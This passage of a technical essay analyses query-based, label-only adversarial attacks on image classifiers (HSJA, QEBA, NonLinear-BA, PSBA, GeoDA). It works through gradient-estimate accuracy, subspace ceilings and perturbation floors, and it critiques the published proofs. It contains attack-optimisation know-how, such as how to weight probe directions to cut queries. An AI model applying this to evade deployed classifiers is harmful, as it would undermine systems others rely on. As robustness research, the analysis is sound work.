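| 0.4 | 45,038 | 26,272 | 1.7 |
| 0.45 | 60,039 | 63,001 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 78,816 | not reachable | – |

The full fourfold saving applies only at low accuracy. The two methods cost the same when

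s² = (ρ² − n/d) / (1 − n/d),

which in this example is a cosine of 0.45, reached after about 59,000 probes. Beyond that, the full space is cheaper. (If ρ² is below n/d, the right-hand side is negative, and the subspace is worse at every accuracy.)

These attacks use far too few probes per estimate to reach this crossover. Even a 25,000-query run of HSJA divides its queries among about fifty estimates. With 100 probes, QEBA reaches a cosine of 0.041, only 8% of the ceiling. At such budgets nearly all the error comes from having too few probes, and the part of the gradient outside the subspace matters mainly because it lowers ρ in the formula. A subspace that captured even less of the gradient could give an equally good estimate if its dimension were low enough.

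Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound that holds with a chosen probability 1 − p for a finite number of independent probes. For a flat boundary and orthonormal W, it guarantees a positive cosine only once B exceeds roughly n²·ln(n/p)/4. With n = 9,408 and p = 0.05, that is about 270 million probes, whereas the formula above gives half the ceiling after fewer than 5,000. The proof bounds the error along each of the n axes as if a single probe could contribute its whole length to that axis. A typical probe contributes only about 1/√n of its length, so the bound overstates the number of probes needed by a factor of order n, apart from the logarithm. It correctly shows that a smaller n and a larger ρ help, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how many queries an attacker needs.

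The ceiling matters more when the subspace is very small. *Subspace Attack* (2019) describes a black-box attack that searches the space spanned by the gradients of reference models, and notes that a successful adversarial example may lie far from this space. An attacker who searches only there may often fail.

One remedy is to add directions from outside the subspace. Ma and colleagues' Prior-Sign-OPT, a variant of Sign-OPT, combines a few reference gradients with fresh random directions from the full image space, so no part of the gradient is permanently excluded from the estimates. However, the method gives every direction the same weight, and their formula for the expected cosine shows how much this can reduce the accuracy of the gradient estimate.

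Suppose one reference gradient has a cosine of 0.1 to the true gradient, and the attacker adds 99 random directions. The best vector in the space spanned by all 100 has a cosine of 0.103, almost all of it due to the reference gradient. Their equally weighted sum has an expected cosine of only 0.030. That is higher than the 0.021 from 100 random directions, but less than a third of what the reference gradient alone would give after one query to determine its sign. Ma and colleagues' second method, Prior-OPT, therefore uses slightly more queries to weight each reference gradient by how well it matches the true one.

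QEBA has a milder form of the same weakness because it samples all 9,408 dimensions equally, even if most of the captured gradient lies in a few hundred of them.

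## Nonlinear projections: what the bounds prove and what they leave open

NonLinear-BA replaces QEBA's matrix W with a neural network trained on gradients. The network can produce some directions more often than others, and its outputs need not lie in a linear subspace. Li and colleagues support the method with an error bound for linear and nonlinear maps and a proof that better nonlinear maps exist. Both results reveal little about the trained networks that the attack uses.

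### Probes from a trained network

Before the attack, Li and colleagues compute the gradient of the classification loss for many training images on five reference models. They then train one of three kinds of network on these gradient images (500,000 of them for ImageNet). An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a shorter "latent" vector, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from that vector. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds randomness to the compression, so that its decoder learns to turn random vectors into plausible images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random vectors into images, and a second network learns to distinguish them from real examples.

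The attack needs only the decoder or generator, which serves as the projection f. The latent vectors of the two autoencoders have 48 × 14 × 14 = 9,408 entries, the same as the dimension of QEBA's subspace. The attacker draws random latent vectors v₁, …, v_B of length one, passes each through f to get a probe direction, and computes

G = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δf(v_b)) · f(v_b).

With f(v) = Wv, this is QEBA's estimate. Running the network costs no queries.

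The method works well if the network's outputs resemble the gradient of the classifier under attack. The resemblance is probably only partial, because the network is trained on loss gradients at ordinary images, while the attacker needs the gradient of S at a boundary point. A plain autoencoder's decoder is also not trained to turn random vectors into gradient-like images.

### A bound for any smooth map

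For the theorem, f produces whole images instead of perturbations. A latent point z₀ gives the boundary point, f(z₀) = x, and the probes are f(z₀ + δv_b). (For QEBA, f(z) = x + Wz and z₀ = 0.) J is the Jacobian of f at z₀, the table of d × n partial derivatives, so a small latent step δv moves the image by about δJv. The theorem concerns the estimate

G = J · (1/B) · Σ φ(f(z₀ + δv_b)) · v_b,

which averages the signed latent vectors and then sends the average through J. The other symbols are as follows.

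- L_f is the Lipschitz constant of f, a bound on how far the image moves per unit of latent distance. For a linear map, it is the largest factor by which J stretches a vector.
- l_f is the smallest factor by which J stretches a vector.
- L_S is the Lipschitz constant of S, a bound on the length of its gradient near x.
- β_f and β_S are the smoothness constants of f and S. If f is linear, β_f is zero.

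The quantity ω combines all the errors due to curvature:

ω = δ · (½β_S·L_f² + ½β_f·L_S + ½δβ_f·β_S·L_f + ⅛δ²β_f²·β_S).

With w = ω/‖Jᵀ∇S‖, which must not exceed 1, and B mutually perpendicular latent vectors, Li and colleagues prove that the expected cosine is at least

(2(1 − w²)^((n−1)/2) − 1) · ‖Jᵀ∇S‖/(L_f·‖∇S‖) · c_n·√(B/n)

and at most

‖Jᵀ∇S‖/(l_f·‖∇S‖) · c_n·√(B/n).

The proof treats S(f(z)) as a function of n latent variables, whose gradient at z₀ is Jᵀ∇S. Because f is curved, the probe can be up to ½β_f·δ² away from x + δJv, which changes S by up to L_S times that distance. The curvature of S adds an error of up to ½β_S times the squared distance from x to the probe, and that distance is at most δL_f + ½β_f·δ². These two error bounds add up to exactly δω, so the label has the right sign whenever the component of v along Jᵀ∇S is larger than w. The argument then proceeds as in the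 full image space, with n in place of d. The last step uses J to translate the latent estimate back into an image. J may stretch the estimate by any factor between l_f and L_f, so these constants appear in the denominators.

For QEBA's orthonormal W, L_f and l_f are both 1 and β_f is 0, so ω is ½δβ_S. The theorem then reduces to QEBA's theorem, with the correction for the shortened gradient.

Curvature in f adds three positive terms to ω. If L_f, L_S, β_f and β_S are all 1 and δ is 0.1, ω is 0.05 for the linear map and 0.105 for the curved map. If the boundary is flat, the linear map has no curvature error, while the curved map still has the term ½δβ_f·L_S. The upper bound doesn't contain β_f, so it is the same for all maps with the same Jacobian.

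When f and S are both linear, the two bounds are equal only if J stretches every direction equally. Li and colleagues remark that the bounds meet in the linear case, but if J stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, the upper bound is three times the lower even when ω is zero. For a trained network, l_f could be close to zero, and the upper bound would then exceed 1 and be useless.

### Two nonlinear maps with a smaller ω

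Li and colleagues prove that some curved maps have a smaller ω than the linear map with the same Jacobian, although curvature looks purely harmful in the general bound. They construct two examples.

One of them shortens every step slightly:

f′(z₀ + z) = x + (1 − κ‖z‖/2) · Jz, with κ = 0.8·β_f/L_f.

A latent step δv, with v of length one, therefore lands at x + δ(1 − κδ/2)·Jv. The linear map sends the same step to x + δJv, which is in the same direction but a little further away. So the curved map at probe radius δ produces exactly the same images as the linear map at the smaller radius

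δ′ = δ(1 − κδ/2).

The linear formula for ω at this radius gives

½δ′β_S·L_f² = ½δβ_S·L_f² − ¼κδ²β_S·L_f² = ½δβ_S·L_f² − (1/5)·β_f·β_S·δ²·L_f,

which is precisely the improvement in the theorem. In the numerical example, δ′ is 0.096 and ω falls from 0.05 to 0.048. An attacker with a linear map can get the same improvement by setting δ to 0.096, or a larger one by setting it to 0.05. Nothing in the theorem discourages this, because it assumes that x lies exactly on the boundary. In a real attack, the boundary offset θ makes a very small radius costly, and it does so equally for both maps.

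The other map pushes each probe along the true gradient:

f′(z₀ + z) = x + Jz ± (k/2)·⟨z, h⟩²·∇S.

Here h is the unit vector along Jᵀ∇S, ⟨z, h⟩ is the component of z along h, the sign is that of ⟨z, h⟩, and k is a small positive constant. The map moves probes that should get a plus sign further into the region of the wanted label and moves the others further out of it. The attacker would have to know ∇S to build it, which would make the probes unnecessary.

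The push also has little effect on the probes whose labels are in doubt, because these have a very small ⟨z, h⟩ and the push shrinks with the square of this component. The theorem guarantees only that ω falls by some positive amount. The proof also has a gap, because Li and colleagues check the smoothness of f′ but not its Lipschitz constant. If J is orthonormal, the push makes f′ stretch some steps by more than L_f, which violates the theorem's assumptions. This doesn't seem to affect the bound, which needs only the Jacobian at z₀.

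Li and colleagues conjecture from the two constructions that good nonlinear maps are "not rare". The constructions are weak evidence for this because one is a linear map with a smaller radius and the other contains the answer. Both theorems also compare lower bounds, and a higher lower bound doesn't imply a higher cosine. There is hardly anything to gain from a nonlinear map anyway, because the loss from curvature at HSJA's probe radius was already below a millionth in the earlier example.

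In their abstract, Li and colleagues promise "checkable sufficient conditions" under which one kind of projection is better than the other, but checking them requires the gradient of the classifier under attack. They also state that an efficient search for good nonlinear maps, with guarantees, remains an open problem, and that they train their networks heuristically. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, omits this qualification and credits NonLinear-BA itself with a higher lower bound than HSJA and QEBA, a claim nobody has proved.

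### The attack adds outputs and the theorem uses the Jacobian

The theorem's estimate applies J to averaged latent vectors, while the attack adds up the network's outputs. The two are identical for a linear map but can be completely different for a nonlinear one.

Suppose the latent space has one dimension, f(v) = (v, v²/2), the boundary is horizontal and the gradient points straight up. The Jacobian at v = 0 is (1, 0), so the theorem's estimate is always horizontal and its cosine with the gradient is zero. In the attack, the latent vectors 1 and −1 give the directions (1, ½) and (−1, ½). Both lead above the boundary and get a plus sign, so their average is (0, ½), which points along the gradient. The outputs of a nonlinear map can therefore contain parts of the gradient that its Jacobian does not contain. This means the ceiling ρ, which is calculated from the Jacobian, does not limit the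 attack, and the theorem's guarantees do not apply to it.

Li and colleagues try to connect the two with an auxiliary function,

F(z) = x + ‖z‖ · f(z/‖z‖).

For a unit vector v, the attack queries the image F(δv) = x + δf(v). To apply the theorem to F, they assume that f is "highly linear" in the unit ball, so that F has a Jacobian at zero. But F follows a straight line along every ray from zero. If it has a Jacobian A there, F(δv) must equal x + δAv, and so f(v) = Av for every unit vector v. The theorem therefore covers the attack only if the network is exactly linear on the sphere from which the attacker draws v.

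The theorem and the attack also work at different scales. The theorem only requires f to be smooth within a distance δ of z₀, and δ was 0.00026 in the earlier example. Almost any smooth network is close to linear over such a short distance. The attack evaluates the network at latent vectors of length one. The vectors may even be much longer, because the pseudocode by Li and colleagues draws them from a normal distribution without rescaling, and a normal random vector with 9,408 entries has a length of about 97.

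Zhang and colleagues' analysis of PSBA models the attack more closely. The estimate they analyze sums the displacements f(δv_b) − f(0), so it doesn't need the Jacobian. Their code, however, uses f(v_b) scaled to length one, without subtracting f(0). If the network's output has a constant part, all the probes in the code share it, whereas the subtraction removes it in the analysis.

### Directional sensitivities

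PSBA's theorems describe how strongly f responds to different directions. Zhang and colleagues write J as a rotation of the latent space followed by a separate stretch along each of n perpendicular image directions. They use the term "sensitivities" for the stretch factors α₁, …, α_n, which are the singular values of J. The sensitivity α₁ belongs to the direction of the projected gradient, which is the part of ∇S inside the space spanned by the columns of J. The captured share ρ refers to the same space. QEBA's W is orthonormal, so all its sensitivities are 1.

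For a point within θ of the boundary, they prove that

cosine between the expected estimate and ∇S ≥ ρ · (1 − (n−1)²δ²/(8α₁²) · E²),

where

E = δγ²/α₁ + γᾱ/α₁ + 1.58·β_f/√(n−1) + γθ/(ρα₁δ),

γ = β_f + β_S·[(α_max + ½δβ_f)² + θ²/δ²] / (ρ‖∇S‖).

In these formulas, α_max is the largest sensitivity and ᾱ is the root mean square of α₂, …, α_n. As before, the expected estimate is the one infinitely many probes would give. If f and S are linear, then γ and E are both zero and the bound equals ρ.

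To cover a finite number of independent probes with probability 1 − p, Zhang and colleagues add one more term to E:

√(Σα_i²) · √((2/B)·ln(n/p)) / (δ·√(n−1)).

With f and S linear, only this term remains, and the number of probes needed for a positive guarantee is proportional to

n · ln(n/p) · Σα_i²/α₁².

As with an orthonormal W, this greatly overstates the number of probes needed. The last factor is still informative, because if α₁ doubles while the other sensitivities stay the same, the guarantee needs only about a quarter as many probes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good map has few dimensions, captures much of the gradient and has a high sensitivity along it. They say this sensitivity can explain NonLinear-BA's gains.

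Both theorems assume that one column of J is parallel to the projected gradient and that all the other columns are perpendicular to it. Without this assumption, unequal sensitivities bias the estimate. If the map is linear and the boundary is flat, the expected estimate points along JJᵀg, where g is the true gradient scaled to length one. This gives more weight to the directions that J stretches most. Suppose the gradient lies halfway between two directions with sensitivities of 3 and 1. The expected estimate then has components in the ratio 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 1, and its cosine to the gradient is 0.78. The estimate would be off by 39° even with infinitely many probes, although the subspace contains the whole gradient.

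### How accurate a linear map can be with few probes

With few probes, this bias hardly matters because the random error is much larger. A short calculation gives the cosine for any linear map f(v) = Jv on a flat boundary.

The label of a probe Jv depends on the sign of its component along g, which is also the component of v along Jᵀg multiplied by the length of Jᵀg. Its average absolute value is about √(2/(πn))·‖Jᵀg‖, so B signed probes add up to B times this amount along the gradient. The average squared length of a probe is ‖J‖_F²/n, where ‖J‖_F² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of J and equals Σα_i². As long as the probes are nearly perpendicular to one another, their signed sum has a length of about √(B/n)·‖J‖_F. Dividing the component by the length gives

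cosine ≈ √(2B/π) · ‖Jᵀg‖/‖J‖_F.

For an orthonormal W, ‖Jᵀg‖ is ρ and ‖J‖_F is √n, which gives the earlier formula. In general, the map behaves like a full image space with ‖J‖_F²/‖Jᵀg‖² dimensions. The numerator measures sensitivity in every direction, and the denominator measures it only along the gradient. The attacker wants this ratio to be small, so it helps to raise the sensitivity in directions where the gradient is likely to lie. This requires only a linear operation, multiplying some entries of the random latent vector by larger numbers before applying W.

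Including the bias gives a formula that also holds for many probes:

cosine ≈ ‖Jᵀg‖ / √(‖JJᵀg‖²/‖Jᵀg‖² + π‖J‖_F²/(2B)).

For example, suppose a 9,408-dimensional subspace has ρ² = 0.25, with 500 of its directions accounting for 0.16 of the gradient's squared length and the other 8,908 for 0.09. The table compares QEBA, which has equal sensitivity in all directions, with a linear map that has a sensitivity of 4 in the 500 directions and 1 in the others.

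| Probes | Cosine, equal sensitivities | Cosine, sensitivities of 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 0.126 | 0.251 |
| 10,000 | 0.318 | 0.382 |
| 100,000 | 0.467 | 0.410 |
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.414 |

With 100 probes, the unequal map more than doubles the cosine, and an attacker with equal sensitivities would need almost six times as many probes to match it. Equal sensitivities are better only above about 27,000 probes per estimate. The gradient split is invented, but the example shows how much an attacker could gain without any nonlinearity.

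The same ratio also determines the cosine for attackers who see scores. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* contains a theorem for unit-length probes with any covariance matrix C, which describes how strongly the probes favour each direction. With few queries q, the theorem gives a best squared cosine of about q·gᵀCg. Setting C to JJᵀ/‖J‖_F² gives a cosine of √q·‖Jᵀg‖/‖J‖_F, which is the label-only formula without the factor √(2/π). The paper also derives how strongly an attacker should favour the gradient of a reference model. For d = 150,528 and 100 queries, its formula puts all the weight on the reference gradient once that gradient's cosine to the true gradient exceeds 0.036.

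Much of a trained network's benefit may come from favoring some directions over others. If a GAN or VAE imitates the reference gradients well, its outputs vary most in the directions in which those gradients vary most. A linear map can do the same if the attacker takes the principal components of the reference gradients, as one version of QEBA already does, and weights each by its standard deviation in the reference data. Li and colleagues compare their networks with HSJA and with QEBA's three subspaces, but not with such a weighted map, so their experiments can't separate the effect of nonlinearity from the effect of favoring some directions. The weighting would also be easy to try in newer attacks such as the one in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026), which confines the random vectors of existing attacks to a low-rank subspace.

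A nonlinear generator has a proven benefit in a related problem, one-bit compressive sensing, where the aim is to recover an unknown vector from the signs of its inner products with random vectors. Labels near a flat boundary are such signs, with the gradient as the unknown vector. Liu, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for 1-bit Compressive Sensing and Binary Stable Embeddings*, bound the number of signs needed when the unknown vector is an output of a generator with a finite Lipschitz constant. They also prove that recovery can tolerate errors in the measurements. They draw the measurement vectors from an ordinary normal distribution and use the generator to recover the unknown vector from the signs, whereas NonLinear-BA uses the generator to choose the probes and then takes a plain average. An attacker could instead search for the latent vector whose output best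 agrees with the labels, but the guarantee would hold only if the generator could produce the gradient of the classifier under attack.

### Measured cosines

The ImageNet cosines mentioned earlier come from attacks that Li and colleagues ran on four ResNet-18 classifiers, one per dataset. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 and MNIST images to 224×224 pixels. The highest tick marks on the axes of their plots roughly indicate the best cosines. The table converts each of these tick values into an effective dimension, ‖J‖_F²/‖Jᵀg‖², assuming 100 probes per estimate and a flat boundary.

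| Dataset | Highest mark on the cosine axis | Effective dimension at that cosine |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.03 | about 71,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | about 6,400 |
| MNIST | 0.15 | about 2,800 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.20 | about 1,600 |

An offset from the boundary would lower the measured cosine, so the true effective dimensions may be smaller, but the differences are still large. The CelebA classifier only detects whether a mouth is slightly open, and Li and colleagues say its gradients have a simpler pattern. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, none of the seven methods they plot seems to get far above the cosine of 0.02 expected from sampling the full space.

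Li and colleagues also observe that attacks with higher cosines reduce the perturbation faster, which supports using cosine similarity as a measure of quality. Linear and nonlinear methods each do better in some of the experiments, so the results don't favour nonlinear maps. Li and colleagues say that these mixed results support their theory well, but the theory doesn't predict which method should do better on which dataset, so almost any result would have been compatible with it.

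Zhang and colleagues report similar measurements for PSBA, which uses a GAN and searches for the best output resolution. Its cosines were usually higher than those of the other methods, especially after few queries. The change of resolution and the GAN both contribute to the higher cosines, so these measurements don't isolate the effect of nonlinearity either.

### Tests of the theory

Li and colleagues also tested whether a smaller ω goes with a higher cosine. Computing ω is difficult because it requires tight Lipschitz and smoothness constants for both networks, so they instead measured the share of probes whose label disagrees with the estimated gradient, meaning those with a plus sign that point away from G or with a minus sign that point towards it. This share had a strong negative correlation with the cosine on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and a weaker one on CelebA.

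The substitute doesn't measure ω, because it compares the labels with the estimate instead of the true gradient, and the estimate is made from those same labels. If the probes are mutually perpendicular, as the theorem assumes, the component of G along each probe always has the sign of that probe's label. The share of disagreements is then zero even if curvature has made every label wrong. Disagreements can arise only when probes overlap and the labels of some outweigh the label of another. With 100 random directions in 9,408 dimensions, the overlaps are far too small for this. The axis for ImageNet nevertheless goes up to 0.3, which suggests that some networks produced very similar outputs. The correlation may therefore show that networks whose outputs vary too little give poor estimates, which has no direct connection with ω.

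Zhang and colleagues' test of sensitivity is more informative. Using their 28×28 GAN, they generated 10,000 probes per estimate and averaged the squared cosine between each probe and the true gradient, reduced to the same size. They used this average as a proxy for α₁², then divided the remaining squared length equally among the other directions to get a typical sensitivity there. On all four datasets, sensitivity was clearly higher along the gradient than in the other directions.

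For a linear map, the average squared cosine is essentially ‖Jᵀg‖²/‖J‖_F², the quantity that determines accuracy with few probes. The measurement is therefore good evidence that the GAN favours the gradient's direction, but a weighted linear map could pass the same test. Reducing the gradient to 28×28 also removes its fine detail, so the result describes only the part of the gradient that an image that size can represent.

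In another test on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues split each probe into its component along the true gradient and the rest, and multiplied the rest by a factor between 0.96 and 1.04. Smaller factors made the attack more effective, as the theory predicts. By the formula for few probes, a factor of 0.96 should raise the cosine by about 4%, so the same cosine should take about 8% fewer queries. A real attacker could not make this change without knowing the gradient, but it let the experiment vary the sensitivities while keeping the network fixed.

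The evidence for the assumption about the columns of J is weaker. Zhang and colleagues calculated the Jacobian of their ImageNet GAN, grouped columns whose cosine was above 0.8 or below −0.8, and compared the groups in pairs. Most pairs were close to perpendicular. But the theorem also requires one column to be parallel to the projected gradient, and the test doesn't involve the gradient. Nearly perpendicular columns are common in high dimensions, and small overlaps among thousands of them can add up. The columns may also differ in length. If they do, a gradient spread over several of them produces the same kind of bias as in the example with sensitivities of 3 and 1, even if the columns are exactly perpendicular.

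## How total queries translate into perturbation size

A run of HSJA or QEBA makes dozens or hundreds of gradient estimates, and the final perturbation size depends on all of them. If the boundary is flat, a short calculation links the total number of queries Q to the distance from the target image.

### The Θ(s²) result

In the NonLinear-BA paper, Li and colleagues derive a query cost from their error bound. Both sides of the bound grow as √B, so an expected cosine of s takes Θ(s²) queries, meaning a number between two constant multiples of s². The constants hide everything else that affects the cost. For an orthonormal W and a small probe radius, solving the earlier formula for B gives

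B = n·s² / (c_n²·ρ²), for B at most n.

In QEBA's subspace, with n = 9,408 and ρ = 0.5, reaching a cosine of 0.02 takes 24 queries and reaching 0.2 takes about 2,365. The formula applies only up to B = n, where the cosine is 0.40.

The proof also requires a positive lower bound, a condition Li and colleagues do not mention. The curvature factor is positive only while w² is below about 1.4/n. For a map that stretches some directions more than others, the hidden constants can differ greatly. In the earlier example with stretches of 3 and 1, the theorem's upper and lower bounds on B differ by a factor of nine.

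This corollary gives the number of queries needed for one estimate of a chosen accuracy, but not the number needed for an attack, because the attacker has no particular cosine to reach. A poor estimate still brings the image a little closer to the target image, and many poor estimates may bring it as close as a few good ones. To compare them, we need to know how much closer an estimate with cosine s brings the image.

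### From cosine to distance on a flat boundary

In an idealised case, the boundary is flat and lies at distance h from the target image, so h is the smallest possible perturbation size. If the attacker's current boundary point is a distance P along the boundary from the point nearest the target image, then by Pythagoras its distance from the target image is √(h² + P²).

The estimate has length one. Its component along the true gradient is s, and the remaining √(1 − s²) points in a random direction parallel to the boundary. In high dimensions, this direction is almost perpendicular to the line between the current point and the nearest one. A step of length ξ therefore lifts the image ξs above the boundary and increases the sideways distance from P to √(P² + ξ²(1 − s²)). The return to the boundary shrinks the whole offset from the target image by the factor h/(h + ξs). The new sideways distance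 P′ satisfies

P′² = h² · (P² + ξ²(1 − s²)) / (h + ξs)².

A longer step makes the return shrink the offset more, but it also adds more sideways error. The best compromise is

ξ = s·P² / ((1 − s²)·h),

and with this step

1/P′² = 1/P² + s² / ((1 − s²)·h²).

In the earlier example, the target image was 3 units behind the boundary and P was 4. With a cosine of 0.6, the best step length is 5. The step and the return reduce P from 4 to 2.83 and the distance to the target image from 5 to 4.12. With the exact gradient, a step of the same length reduced the distance to 3.35.

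For B independent probes in the full image space, the earlier formula for the cosine gives s²/(1 − s²) = 2B/(πd). Each probe therefore adds the same amount, 2/(πd·h²), to 1/P², whichever estimate it belongs to. The cost of an estimate grows as s² and so does its benefit, so the two cancel. After Q probes, starting from P₀,

1/P² = 1/P₀² + 2Q/(πd·h²).

The start soon stops mattering. For a 224×224 image and a P₀ of 30h, the probes outweigh it after about 260 queries. From then on,

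distance ≈ h · √(1 + πd/(2Q)).

In a subspace, n replaces d. The distance from the target image to the boundary, measured within the subspace, is h/ρ instead of h, so

distance ≈ (h/ρ) · √(1 + πn/(2Q)).

This perturbation size equals h divided by the cosine that a single estimate from all Q probes would reach. An attacker could use all the probes for one estimate, return to the target image and move along the estimated direction until the label changes. If the estimate has a cosine of s, the label changes at a distance of h/s. The loop does equally well with small batches because the offset from the target image is a weighted sum of all the earlier estimates, plus a shrinking remnant of the starting offset, and the best step lengths weight the estimates correctly.

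The table applies the formula to d = 150,528 and to QEBA's subspace.

| Total queries | Distance in the full space (ρ = 1, n = d) | Distance in the subspace (ρ = 0.5, n = 9,408) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.4h | 7.9h |
| 5,000 | 6.9h | 4.0h |
| 20,000 | 3.6h | 2.6h |
| about 59,000 | 2.2h | 2.2h |
| 200,000 | 1.5h | 2.1h |
| No limit | h | 2h |

The subspace's advantage shrinks much earlier here than it did for single estimates. There, with 100 probes per estimate, the subspace needed a quarter as many queries however long the attack ran. Here, a full-space attack needs 3.2 times as many queries to match the subspace's result at 5,000 queries, and only twice as many to match its result at 20,000. The crossover is still at 59,000 queries, but that is now the total for the whole run rather than for one estimate. The best n therefore depends on the total query budget, even if every batch is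 small.

Measurements in *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) show the same trend for another label-only attack. On ImageNet, the median distance after 1,000 queries was 11.76 with full-space probes and 8.16 with low-frequency ones. The distances were 3.35 and 2.51 after 5,000 queries, and 1.06 and 1.01 after 20,000. The full-space distance was thus 44% larger after 1,000 queries, 33% larger after 5,000 and only 5% larger after 20,000.

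### The perturbation floor

The distance in the subspace stays above h/ρ no matter how many queries the attacker makes. Each step adds a vector from the span of W to the image, and each return only rescales the offset from the target image, so the offset always lies in the span of W and the starting offset. As the starting offset's contribution shrinks, only directions from W remain, and the shortest offset in those directions that reaches a flat boundary has length h/ρ.

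The starting offset could lower the floor slightly, because it gives the attack one more direction to use. But if the first boundary point is 30h from the target image, the cosine between the offset and the gradient is only 1/30, so the offset usually adds little to the captured share.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied this floor in *Robustness of classifiers*, before any of these attacks existed. They compared the smallest perturbation that changes the label with the smallest one that does so inside a given subspace. Their proof shows that, for a linear boundary between two classes and any subspace, the first is exactly ρ times as long as the second. For a random subspace, ρ is about √(n/d), so restricting the perturbation to that subspace makes the smallest one about √(d/n) times as long.

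Fawzi and colleagues' theorem gives a range for the factor and a probability, dependent on the number of classes, that the factor falls within it. For 1,000 classes, d = 150,528 and n = 9,408, the factor is within 4% of 4 with a probability of at least 90%. A subspace with one hundredth of the dimensions gives a factor of 10, and they note that the perturbation may still be too small to see.

The result extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is low enough. For n = d/16, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least about 80 times the smallest perturbation. The factor is then between roughly 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/n). Measurements on real networks were much closer to the flat-boundary prediction than this range guarantees. For four networks and subspaces down to d/100, the average ratio of measured to predicted length was between 1.00 and 1.10, using 1,000 test images per network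 and a new random subspace for each image. For the ImageNet network VGG-19 at n = d/16, it was 1.02.

QEBA's subspace has the same dimension as in that last case, but with ρ = 0.5 its floor is 2h instead of 4h. Even 2h may be small in absolute terms. Chen and colleagues cite an average distance of 0.96 for the C&W attack, a white-box attack, in the targeted setting on ImageNet. If h is about that size, the floor is 1.9, or an MSE of 0.000024, which is well below the strictest threshold in QEBA's experiments. The floor therefore doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants to pass such a threshold, but it does matter to a tester who wants to know the true distance to the boundary. However many queries the tester makes in the same subspace, the measured distance will be at least twice the true one.

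For a trained network used as a projection, the floor depends on the span of all the outputs the attack uses. This may explain why Li and colleagues found that the GAN version of NonLinear-BA stopped improving after relatively few queries on datasets with complex gradients. They suspect unstable GAN training. A GAN that produces only a narrow range of outputs would also have a low captured share, so its attack would stall at a high floor.

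### What the calculation leaves out

The probes stay so close to the boundary point that curvature hardly affects their labels. But the attack moves about 150,000 times HSJA's probe radius, and the boundary may turn over that distance. If it does, the directions estimated in early iterations are no longer right, but they still contribute to the offset.

GeoDA's results show that the boundary's curvature matters. GeoDA estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary from signed probes, then returns to the target image and moves along the newest estimate until the label changes. It repeats this from the new boundary point without reusing the old estimates, so on a flat boundary it should spend all its queries on one estimate. In the experiments by Rahmati and colleagues, however, a single iteration performed worst, dividing the queries equally among iterations did better, and giving later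 iterations more queries did best.

They also derive how fast the batches should grow. With exact perpendicular directions and bounded curvature, they prove that the excess over the smallest distance eventually shrinks by a constant factor λ in each iteration. With finite batches B₁, …, B_T, the final excess differs from λ^T times the initial excess by at most

γ · Σ λ^(T−i) · r_i / √B_i,

with high probability, where r_i is the distance in iteration i and γ measures the spread of the probes. Minimising this error for a fixed total gives batches that grow by a factor of λ^(−2/3). The attacker doesn't know λ, so Rahmati and colleagues tried several values on ten images and chose 0.6. Each batch is then 41% larger than the one before, starting from 70 queries.

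The error term is large at realistic query budgets. For full-space probes with unit variance on a 224×224 image, γ is at least 388. With 20,000 queries and λ = 0.6, the last batch has about 5,800 probes and alone adds five times the current distance to the error term. The theorem guarantees a result near the minimum only when the last batch is larger than d.

HSJA's batches also grow, but more slowly, so the second half of its iterations uses about 65% of the probes. If early estimates become outdated, growing batches should work better than QEBA's constant ones. The flat-boundary formula can't capture this difference.

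The best step length depends on h and s, which the attacker doesn't know. HSJA uses the current distance divided by √t, which is almost ideal on a flat boundary. Once the start no longer matters, and while the distance is still several times h, the best step is about P·√(B/Q), which equals P/√t when the batches are equal. HSJA's batches grow, but by the same approximation its rule gives a final distance only about 2% larger than the best steps would.

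The rule works less well close to the floor, where the distance stops shrinking but P keeps shrinking. In QEBA's subspace after 20,000 queries in batches of 100, HSJA's step would be about 1.5 times the best length. A step that long still makes about three quarters of the possible progress, but a step twice the best length makes almost none.

On a flat boundary, a step of any size along a gradient estimate that has a positive cosine with the true gradient keeps the label the attacker wants, so HSJA would never have to halve the step. If the boundary curves back towards the image, HSJA does have to halve it, and the attack then moves more slowly than the formula predicts.

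The formula counts only probes, but the attacks also make other queries. In a 20,000-query run, HSJA uses about 6% of its queries for the step and the binary search, which raises the distance by about 3%. The NonLinear-BA run described earlier used 100 probes and 17 other queries per iteration, so 15% of its queries were not probes, which raises the distance by at most 8%.

The last two omissions are minor, so curvature is probably the main reason real attacks do worse. With h = 0.96, the full-space formula predicts a distance of 6.7 after 5,000 queries and 3.4 after 20,000. Chen and colleagues measured medians of 38.8 and 10.95 for targeted HSJA on ImageNet. The image C&W finds may also lie on a part of the boundary that HSJA never reaches from its source image, and the requirement that all colour values stay between 0 and 1 may hinder the attack.

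### Convergence theorems

The theorem by Chen and colleagues on HSJA's loop with exact gradients also gives a convergence rate, provided that S is smooth and its gradient on the boundary never gets close to zero. They measure progress by r_t, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line from the target image to the current boundary point. At the nearest boundary point, r_t is 1. For step sizes equal to the current distance divided by t^a, with a between ½ and 1, the theorem states that

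1 − r_t ≤ c · t^(a−1)

for some constant c.

The proof has a gap at the end. Chen and colleagues show that a sum over all iterations is finite and conclude that its terms shrink faster than 1/t. That doesn't follow, because a finite sum can contain occasional larger terms. The argument does prove the rate for the best iterate found so far. The theorem also doesn't quite cover HSJA's own step size, which uses a = ½, because the proof requires a > ½.

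The theorem describes a different difficulty from the one HSJA faces. With the exact gradient and a flat boundary, one very long step followed by the return to the boundary would land almost exactly on the nearest point. The theorem's rate reflects the smaller steps that a curved boundary requires. HSJA's gradient estimates have a cosine of about 0.02 with the true gradient, and on a flat boundary this error limits the attack.

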